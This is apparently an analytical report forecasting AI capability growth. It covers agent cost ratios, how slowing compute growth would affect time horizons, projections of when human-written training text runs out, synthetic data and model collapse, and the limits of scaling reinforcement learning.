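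Ord predicts that the wait for cheap agents will lengthen with each generation, which requires the ratio of AI cost to human cost at release to keep rising. Gundlach and colleagues' data suggest that it could. The cost of running frontier models on the same benchmark questions rose 3- to 18-fold a year, and what people charge to answer them presumably did not. If the ratio at release triples each year and prices at a fixed capability fall fivefold a year, an ability released one year later becomes affordable 1 + ln 3 / ln 5, or 1.7, years later. A measured horizon that doubles every four months would then give an affordable horizon that doubles every 6.7 months.

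This slowdown would start only once new agents cost more than people at release. In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cost ratio of about 0.03. If the ratio tripled every year, it would reach 1 in just over three years. At the extreme rate of 18-fold a year, it would take 14 months.

### Computing growth and horizon growth

Prices aside, horizons may lengthen more slowly if developers can no longer increase their computing so quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the horizon as a function of computing and algorithms:

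h = F(A · C)

C is the computation used for training, and A is a multiplier for the quality of algorithms, so A · C is "effective" computation. If F is a power law with exponent γ, the growth rates (written g) satisfy

g_h = γ · (g_C + g_A)

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each new idea is harder to find than the last. In the long run, the model makes algorithmic progress proportional to growth in computation for experiments, so g_A = ρ · g_E. If training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research computing, both grow at the same rate g, and

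g_h = γ · (1 + ρ) · g

Halving the growth rate of computing therefore doubles the time the horizon takes to double. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective computation. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for ρ at OpenAI.

A test of the power law compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where algorithms were nearly constant. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within each family and benchmark, and 95% after adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training computation. However, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the curves flattened slightly for the largest models.

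The forecasts use OpenAI's projections of its computing spending up to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025. In these projections, computing growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success is forecast for 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it comes seven years later than the simple trend predicts. If returns to computation diminish, as the flattening may indicate, even a one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years, compared with two years in the main forecast.

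These dates already seem too late. At seven months per doubling, a one-month horizon in 2029 would imply a one-week horizon no earlier than late 2027, but Faisal reports a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. If horizons doubled every four months from 40 hours, they would reach about 400 hours by the start of 2028, just as OpenAI's projected growth slows. If the doubling time then rose to eight months, a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would arrive nine months later than if it had stayed at four. The proportional link could still hold, but the delayed tasks would be much longer than the 2025 forecast suggests.

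### Algorithms when computing stops growing

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimates to attribute 46% of horizon growth to algorithms (range 31% to 71%) and the rest to computing. If computing stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a four-month horizon doubling time would lengthen to 8.7 months (5.6 to 13 months across that range).

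Whether algorithms could keep improving at that pace is disputed. In Whitfill and colleagues' model they could not, because progress keeps slowing when the supply of computing for experiments is fixed. The horizon would still grow without limit, but each doubling would take longer than the last. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving computing growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

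Tadepalli considers whether AI could take over research, so that progress accelerates with computing and human staff both fixed. This requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both the work AI gets from a unit of computing (the efficiency return) and the limit set by tasks that only people can do (the capability return). Both returns must therefore exceed 1, and the central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

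Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of such an acceleration. The efficiency estimate has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 and depends heavily on the threefold annual improvement that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from open models' prices. The model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, which is the bottleneck Whitfill and colleagues assume, so it cannot show that AI researchers would overcome that bottleneck.

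### Spending and supply in late 2026

Computing budgets were still growing quickly in late 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's was growing threefold. If fourfold growth continued, Anthropic would be spending $160 billion a year by late 2027 and $640 billion by late 2028. For comparison, Alphabet plans $195–205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*.

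The proportional model gives a rough estimate of what would happen if these rates fell. The table assumes that fourfold growth in spending currently corresponds to a doubling time of four months, and that computing gets 30% cheaper each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use.

| Annual growth in spending | Annual growth in computing | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 5.7-fold | 4 months |
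| 3-fold | 4.3-fold | 4.8 months |
| 2-fold | 2.9-fold | 6.6 months |
| None | 1.4-fold | 20 months |

The starting assumption favors the model. With Whitfill and colleagues' parameters, fourfold growth in spending implies a doubling time of about five and a half months, but recently measured doubling times are shorter. Perhaps algorithms, including those for training models to reason, have improved faster than the model assumes. The spending totals also include the cost of serving customers, which the model excludes.

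The rapid fall in prices could make this spending harder to sustain. If the price of a new capability drops by two-thirds in its first quarter, its developer has little time to earn back what it spent. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that large profits are hard to imagine when any lead is so brief. Training costs, meanwhile, have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

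Growth in the supply of AI chips had not visibly slowed by early 2026. Memory bandwidth limits how fast these chips can generate text. The combined bandwidth of the world's AI chips had grown 4.1-fold a year and reached 70 million terabytes per second by March, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In October, Epoch AI argued that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

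Individual sites may be a tighter constraint. Epoch posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* predict that no data centre will have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, with a return to the earlier trend around the end of that year. Such a pause would mainly affect training runs that need one very large site, because companies can spread inference over many sites.

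Longer tasks also strain total budgets, even if the cost ratio stays constant. When horizons double every four months, the longest task becomes eight times as long after a year, so each attempt at it costs eight times as much. A budget that grows fourfold over that year pays for half as many such attempts. This affects developers as well as customers, because reinforcement learning and testing on long tasks both require many attempts.

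### Whether longer tasks are worth more per hour

Rising costs per human-hour could make sense if the value of a task grew faster than its length. That assumption is hard to defend when a person could do the work instead, because people charge by the hour and a buyer has little reason to pay an AI more than a person for the same result.

Longer tasks need less supervision per hour of work. Suppose a person earning $100 an hour needs half an hour to hand over any task and check the result. Before the AI's own cost, delegating a one-hour task then saves $50, while delegating an eight-hour task saves $750, or $94 an hour. But the saving stays below $100 an hour however long the task is, so it cannot offset an AI cost per hour that keeps rising. On Ord's reading of GPT-5's costs, tasks 2.7 times as long cost 25 times as much to attempt. To justify that increase, a task's value would have to rise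 faster than the cube of its length.

Buyers also differ in what they want from a better model. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One has to check the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often. Success cannot exceed 100%, so the most expensive models eventually offer this engineer almost no improvement. The other wants an agent that can do the longest possible tasks at an acceptable error rate. This engineer keeps gaining from larger models, and so is the only one of the two who would keep paying for frontier models.

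The case for disproportionate value is stronger when a few long tasks delay the rest of a project, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. With unlimited computing to run AI researchers, this would raise research output about tenfold per doubling in the baseline case. With the lowest values Tadepalli considers for the two parameters behind this figure, output would rise only 1.4-fold, less than the twofold increase in task length.

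When computing is limited, most of the gain from longer horizons disappears. Suppose AI supplies ten times as much research labour as people do and can perform 60% of the work. In Tadepalli's baseline, doubling the horizon raises that share to 84% and multiplies research output by about 1.8. Further doublings could add less than 5% in total, because the available AI labour would already be almost fully used.

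## When human-written training text runs out

Developers get the most from extra computation by enlarging both the model and the text it learns from, but the stock of public human-written text grows by only about 7% a year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) forecast that language models will use all of the suitable text between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers train small models on very large amounts of text. This revised an earlier forecast, published under the same title by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), that high-quality text would run out in 2024.

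### How much text a training run needs

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training on one token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs

C = 6 · N · D

operations in total. For a fixed budget C, a larger model leaves less computation for reading text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described this trade-off in 2022 with a formula that Villalobos and colleagues adopt:

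L = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

L is the reducible loss, the part of the model's prediction error that more training can remove, and A, B, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to experiments. The first term stays high if the model is too small, and the second if there is too little training text. For a given amount of training compute, the error is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, and training at this ratio is called compute-optimal. The standard example is DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

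Replacing N with D/20 in the cost formula gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

D = √(20 · C / 6)

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A compute-optimal run of that size would train a model of two trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens. With 100 times the computation, the model and the text would each be ten times larger, which would require about 410 trillion tokens. These estimates assume that all the computation goes into pretraining. If half of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations went into reinforcement learning, the run would need about 29 trillion tokens.

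### How much public text exists

The 2024 estimate starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. To estimate the size of Google's index, Villalobos and colleagues measured how often each of 100 words appears in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for the same words. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also about 250 billion pages, with a 95% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At roughly 2,000 tokens per page, the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens (130 trillion to 2,100 trillion).

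This method has known weaknesses. The result counts came from Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as its website for the same words. The word frequencies may also be unrepresentative. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, are in English, but one estimate for the whole web is 20%. Correcting for that could make the estimated size of the index up to 2.25 times larger.

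Google's index has not grown steadily over the past decade, even though the number of internet users has risen. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that broken links may offset new pages (most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year), or that Google drops its least valuable pages to keep the index at a manageable size. They therefore model the growth of the stock of text from the number of people online, assuming that each user writes the same amount every year. In a later study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI projected that the indexed web would grow by 50% by 2030.

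Much of this text is unsuitable for training. Developers remove duplicates, spam and badly written pages, and *RePro* (2025) notes that standard filtering often discards a large portion of what they collect. But a model can learn from the same text more than once. Adjusting for both filtering and repetition, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

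Epoch estimates that repeating text in training multiplies the effective stock by two to five. The indexed web holds 510 trillion raw tokens, so filtering must keep between 12% and 29% of them to yield 300 trillion effective tokens. For example, keeping a fifth leaves 102 trillion tokens, and training on those three times gives 306 trillion.

### When demand reaches the stock

Villalobos and colleagues project demand for training text in two ways and combine the results. One projection extends the past growth of training datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other converts a forecast of the computation available for the largest training run into tokens, assuming compute-optimal training. The projections give similar growth rates, because computation that grows fivefold a year requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text each year. In the median forecast, demand reaches the effective stock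 in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Epoch expects the largest training run to use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations by 2028.

A simple calculation reproduces the median. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and its computation corresponds to 41 trillion tokens. Reaching 300 trillion takes 7.3 times as much text and therefore 54 times as much computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, that takes ln 54 / ln 5, or about 2.5 years, which is the start of 2028.

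The date is not very sensitive to the size of the stock. If the stock is k times larger and computation grows by a factor of g each year, exhaustion comes later by

Δt = 2 · ln k / ln g

years. With g = 5, a stock three times larger delays exhaustion by only 16 months. The growth of computation matters more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the largest training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. The table shows both growth rates, starting from Grok 4.

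| Effective stock | Computation grows 5-fold a year | Computation grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | August 2026 | mid-2027 |
| 300 trillion tokens | start of 2028 | late 2029 |
| 900 trillion tokens | spring 2029 | spring 2032 |

The earliest of these dates has already passed. A compute-optimal training run on 100 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times as many as Grok 4 took. No run of that size is publicly known, but developers of the leading models rarely publish such figures.

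### Why the 2022 forecast was too early

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of high-quality text from the makeup of the training sets then in use. About half of the text in those sets came from web pages and other user-written material, and most of the rest came from books, scientific papers, news and code. They estimated that digitised books held 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, papers 0.6 to 1 trillion, and public code the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. They assumed that these three sources would make up 30% to 50% of any high-quality dataset, which gave a total of 9 trillion words (90% interval 4.6 to 17 trillion), or about 11 trillion tokens.

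Datasets were doubling in size every 16 months. Extending that trend gave a median date of mid-2024 for using up high-quality text, and projecting from computing budgets gave early 2024. The stock of ordinary web text was far larger, with a median exhaustion date of 2032 based on the dataset trend and 2040 based on computing budgets.

This forecast was right about how fast datasets would grow. Databricks trained its DBRX model on 12 trillion tokens in March 2024, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion a month later, so datasets passed the estimated limit of 11 trillion tokens almost exactly when predicted. They kept growing because the estimate of the stock of text was too low. Under the fixed recipe, web text counted only in proportion to the available books, papers and code, no matter how much web text existed.

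In 2023, Penedo and colleagues, who built RefinedWeb, showed that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections, which raised Epoch's estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found the same year that training on the same text several times does little harm, which added the factor of two to five for repetition. Together these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, which accounts for much of the increase to the new estimate of 300 trillion.

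The estimated stock thus grew about thirtyfold between the two versions, but the exhaustion date moved by only four years, from 2024 to 2028. The formula for Δt gives almost the same delay, 4.2 years. The new stock estimate lies far outside the 2022 confidence interval, which allowed for errors in counting books and papers but not for a change in what developers consider usable text. The 2024 interval doesn't allow for such a change either, so it may also be too narrow.

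### Training smaller models on more text

Compute-optimal training gives the best model for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save money by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio.

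If the ratio of tokens to parameters is k times the optimal one, the text needed is D = √(20 · k · C / 6). This is √k times as much text as optimal training needs, and the model is smaller by the same factor. At Grok 4's level of computation, fivefold overtraining takes 91 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion. Hundredfold overtraining takes about 410 trillion, more than the whole effective stock, for a model a tenth of the optimal size.

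To see how far this might go, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer that divides a fixed computing budget between training a model and running it for customers. The developer chooses the model's size, the amount of text and the price per token, P, to maximise profit. The number of tokens customers buy, I, depends on quality and price:

I = I₀ · L⁻ʳ · P⁻ʰ

Here r sets how strongly demand responds to a better model, and h sets how strongly it responds to a lower price. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable plan is close to compute-optimal. With r = 7 and h = 2, it overtrains about fivefold, and the stock runs out in 2027. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, overtraining reaches about a hundredfold at 5 × 10²⁵ operations and increases with the budget, and the stock runs out in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues chose these values as plausible examples rather than measuring them, so the early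 dates are scenarios.

Long tasks strengthen the incentive to overtrain, because savings per token add up when an agent processes millions of tokens. A developer that overtrains to cut the cost of long tasks runs out of training text sooner.

### Disclosed datasets and newer estimates

Actual training sets provide a check on the forecast. The figures below come from a table by Epoch AI. Some recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The last column counts only these active parameters because they determine the computation needed.

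| Model | Release | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
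| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 484 |

These sizes barely changed after early 2024, but other developers used larger datasets. In spring 2025, Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3. If datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached 36 trillion in April 2025, so the largest disclosed datasets were growing as forecast. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in the second half of 2027.

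A separate Epoch AI page puts the growth of language datasets higher, at 3.7-fold a year. From the same starting point, datasets growing at that rate would have reached 55 trillion tokens by April 2025 and exhausted the stock in the summer of 2026. Both companies reported fewer than 55 trillion tokens, so the slower rate fits the disclosed figures better.

The evidence for 2026 is much weaker. The two demand projections imply datasets of roughly 120 to 145 trillion tokens by November, at least three times the size of Llama 4 Scout's. The most recent model in Epoch's table is from July 2025, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally disclose the size of their training sets. Reported totals can also include images and AI-written text, which do not use up the stock of human-written text.

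Overtraining has become much more common among models whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that their ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022, and that recent models have about 20 times the compute-optimal ratio. At that ratio, Grok 4 would have needed about 180 trillion tokens, and the largest training runs would have exhausted the stock of human-written text in early 2026.

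But a higher ratio of tokens to active parameters does not require a larger dataset. Developers trained Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 on almost the same amount of text, yet Kimi K2 has over 12 times as many tokens per active parameter because it has far fewer active parameters. By the formula C = 6ND, its training took about a thirteenth of the computation. Overtraining makes human-written text run out sooner only if developers also keep increasing the computation used for each run.

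In a broader study of scaling published later in 2024, Epoch extended the estimate to images, video and audio, which it thought would probably triple the available data. Allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and the value of other media, it estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations. If training runs grew fivefold a year from the size of Grok 4's, they would reach the lower figure in mid-2028 and the upper one in mid-2033. The Decoder reported that data was the most uncertain of the constraints in the study, which also covered electricity and chips.

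Epoch's page on the text stock still gave the 2024 figures in May 2026. Some researchers describe the shortage as close. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025), for example, says that training of the leading models is close to exhausting high-quality web data. The dataset sizes disclosed up to mid-2025 do not show this, since even 40 trillion tokens is less than a seventh of the effective stock.

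### Private text and other media

The forecast excludes text that search engines cannot reach. To estimate the amount on closed platforms, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied users, posts per user and average post length for several social networks. Facebook has about three billion users and has accumulated roughly 100 trillion tokens. They then divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic to extrapolate to all platforms. The resulting estimates ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion.

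| Source outside the forecast | Rough size in text tokens |
|---|---|
| Closed platforms | 760 trillion |
| Instant messages | over 1,000 trillion |
| Email | 625 trillion |
| Images | a few hundred trillion |
| Video | about 1,000 trillion |

These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. For instant messages, Villalobos and colleagues converted an average of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens. Their own rule of 0.8 words per token gives about seven tokens, so they underestimated that source by more than a third. The error hardly affects the date when text runs out, because they calculate that using text from closed platforms would delay it by a couple of years, and adding instant messages by less than one more.

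The sizes for images and video depend on an even rougher conversion. One image counts as 30 tokens, a middle value between an estimated minimum of three and the several hundred that image-processing models often use. One second of video counts as one image. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that most of the useful information in video may be in the speech, which provides at most four or five tokens a second. Video is much easier to produce than text, though. If all the image sensors made in 2020 recorded continuously for a year, they would produce about 1,000 times as much video as the web now holds. It is unclear whether such footage would help a model with long software tasks.

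### Access restrictions and licences

Much of the text outside the forecast is private, and training on it could expose personal information to a model's users. Epoch considers large-scale use unlikely for legal reasons and because the data is divided among competing companies. The 2022 version estimated that a single well-funded company such as Google could very likely obtain about 100 trillion words, and that all the technology companies together had access to about ten times as many. Collecting ten times more than that would require a worldwide effort to record messages, phone calls and video meetings.

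Public text can become unavailable too. Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, or they can block them, require a login or go to court. If computation grows fivefold a year, the formula for Δt implies that losing a quarter of the effective stock brings exhaustion forward by about four months, and losing half brings it forward by about ten.

This calculation probably understates the harm because it treats all text as equally valuable. Publishers of news, books and research have the most to gain from charging for access, so restrictions may remove the best text first. Restrictions would also affect developers unequally. A company that already has a copy of a website would lose only the newer material, unless a court also forbids it to train on the old copy. A company that owns a large platform could still use its users' posts, as far as privacy law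 allows.

Developers can regain access to text by paying for licences. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it. According to Epoch, leading developers were then spending far less on data than on computing. If text became scarcer than computing, they could afford to pay much more for it, although smaller developers might not.

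### What happens after the text runs out

In the forecast, exhaustion occurs when the largest training set is as large as the effective stock. Developers could still train bigger models on the same 300 trillion tokens, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. In the formula for L, A/Nᵃ would continue to shrink while B/Dᵇ stayed fixed. Progress would slow and eventually stop, because the error could never fall below B/Dᵇ.

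Undertraining can improve a model by at most about as much as 100 times more computation would if text were unlimited. In a compute-optimal model, limited model size and limited data contribute about equally to the reducible loss, so even an infinitely large model would only halve it. With unlimited text, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is computation, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much computation. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that getting most of this gain by undertraining would take 100 to 1,000 times more computation. They expect undertraining to sustain progress, at a slowing pace, for another three to six years.

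If nothing else improved, growth in task length would slow severely. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective computation, so a hundredfold gain would allow about three doublings, making the horizon eight times longer. Over three to six years, that is one doubling every one to two years, compared with one about every four months in 2026. The horizon would then stop growing. The estimate is crude because it applies a relationship from past models to a kind of training nobody has tried at this scale. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and better algorithms, which have contributed much of the recent growth.

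Villalobos and colleagues think AI progress could continue after human-written text runs out. In its summary of their study, Epoch writes that progress beyond 2030 will need new methods, and names AI-generated text, other kinds of data and more efficient learning as the most promising. Epoch expects these efforts to succeed because developers will put much more money into them once data is scarcer than computing.

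## Other sources of training data and their effect on task length

Running out of human-written text would probably slow the growth of task length but not stop it, because much of the recent growth came from training after pretraining. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's models rose about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to roughly six hours, while their ability to predict text hardly changed. But training after pretraining also needs data, and its tasks become more expensive and less informative as they get longer.

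### What pretraining contributed between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, shows how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predicted text before any later training. OpenAI tests each model on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, and calculates

log-perplexity = −(1/n) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sample and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. A lower value means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to solve open mathematical problems about 0.76. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

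*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

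Other evidence on that period supports this. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

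OpenAI's curve may understate what pretraining contributed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it splits text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for that. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some improvement. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. OpenAI may also have used better pretraining methods to make models cheaper instead of more accurate. A plot against training computation would show this, and Raschka (2026) regrets in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI did not publish one.

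The faster improvement in 2026 suggests that a shortage of text was not yet holding OpenAI back. The company attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. But the test sample is code, so a developer could improve its score by training on more code even if other kinds of text were running short. Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic, also falling over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

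Task horizons did not grow faster when progress in pretraining sped up. METR's doubling time was 89 days (about 2.9 months) for models since 2024, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for November 2026. Perhaps gains from reinforcement learning were slowing as those from pretraining picked up. If so, a text shortage would do more harm now than in 2024, when growth depended less on pretraining. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's curve covers one company, while METR's trend follows the best models from several.

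### Repeating and improving the same text

Developers short of text can train on what they have several times. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to nine billion parameters. They describe the value of repetition as

D = U · [1 + R · (1 − e^(−(m − 1)/R))]

U is the amount of unique text, m is the number of passes through it, and D is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R, about 15.4, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. After four passes, D is 3.7 times U, so repeated text is almost as useful as fresh text. D rises to 10.6 times U after 16 passes and about 15 times U after 40, and it can't exceed 16.4 times U.

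Epoch's estimate of the effective stock of text already includes a two- to fivefold increase from repetition. A 15-fold increase instead of a threefold one would postpone exhaustion by about two years if training computation grows fivefold a year, and would require each run to process the text 40 times.

Later work found more efficient uses of spare computation. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of training data. With the usual settings, larger models and more passes eventually made results worse, because the models memorised the text. They avoided this by penalising large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual. They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions. They estimated by extrapolation that, with unlimited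 model size and an unlimited number of models, the combined method would match the baseline with 5.2 times less data.

A single smaller model trained to imitate the group kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the gain need not make inference more expensive. Kim and colleagues predict from their scaling curves that the gain persists with more data, but their training set was about 1.5 million times smaller than the effective stock of data. If the gain held at that scale, it would be worth about two more years.

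Better selection of text has helped more than better model design. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two. Newer text collections reduced the computation needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two-thirds of the combined 44-fold gain.

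These gains came from collecting web pages more widely and from extracting and filtering their text better, so text can become more useful even when its quantity barely grows. But the largest runs in the test used 10¹⁹ operations, about a fifty-millionth of the number used to train Grok 4. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, so the scores are weak evidence about performance on long tasks.

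### Synthetic text and model collapse

AI-written text is unlimited, but a model trained only on other models' output gets worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

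This happens because a finite sample contains too few rare cases, so the next model assigns them an even lower probability, and after enough generations they disappear. In the simplest example, each generation draws M numbers from the previous generation's bell curve and fits a new curve to them. The expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each time. With M = 100, it falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to below 1% after 500.

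Developers need not throw the real data away, though. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor degradation when each generation kept a tenth of the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. In a simple regression model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, generation i adds an error of only 1/i² of the first, so the total never exceeds

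1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same difference.

Synthetic data can prevent further progress even when the damage it does is bounded. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues proved in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), for a simplified model, that even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop larger datasets from improving performance. How far this applies to real training depends on the kind of synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over a thousand language models on different mixtures. At large data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased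 text alone was no faster, and training on textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch led to the deterioration that theories of collapse predict.

Rephrasing works because most of the information still comes from people. *RePro*, which trained a small model to rewrite web pages faithfully, reports two to three times better use of the original text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* reports a threefold gain from adding machine-written explanations. A threefold gain delays data exhaustion by about 16 months, but it probably overlaps with the gains from repetition, since both methods extract more from the same pages.

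Automatic checks can make synthetic data more than a rearrangement of human text. If a model writes a hundred programs and a developer keeps the ten that pass their tests, the selection contains information the model did not have. Reinforcement learning applies this principle directly by training the model on the scores of its own attempts.

### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that reinforcement learning cannot replace growth in pretraining for long. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, the square of the increase in inference. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more training, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Ord concludes that a step of that size through reinforcement learning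 alone would take 1,000², or a million, times more of it.

Reinforcement learning has nevertheless been worthwhile, because developers started with very little of it. Ord estimated that by October 2025 they had increased the computation used for it about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. They could do this only while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total. For Grok 4, xAI reported using about as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. From that point, using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises total training computation 5.5-fold (from 2 units to 11), and using 100 times as much raises it about 50-fold.

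Several forecasts of slower horizon growth rely on the same arithmetic. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes the recent acceleration as a plausible one-time effect of reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, which would bring the older trend forward by less than a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* sketched a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but METR's November figures, as Faisal reports them, show no such return. Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. He adds that higher spending on inference could keep horizons rising, in which case a benchmark that ignores cost might not show the problem.

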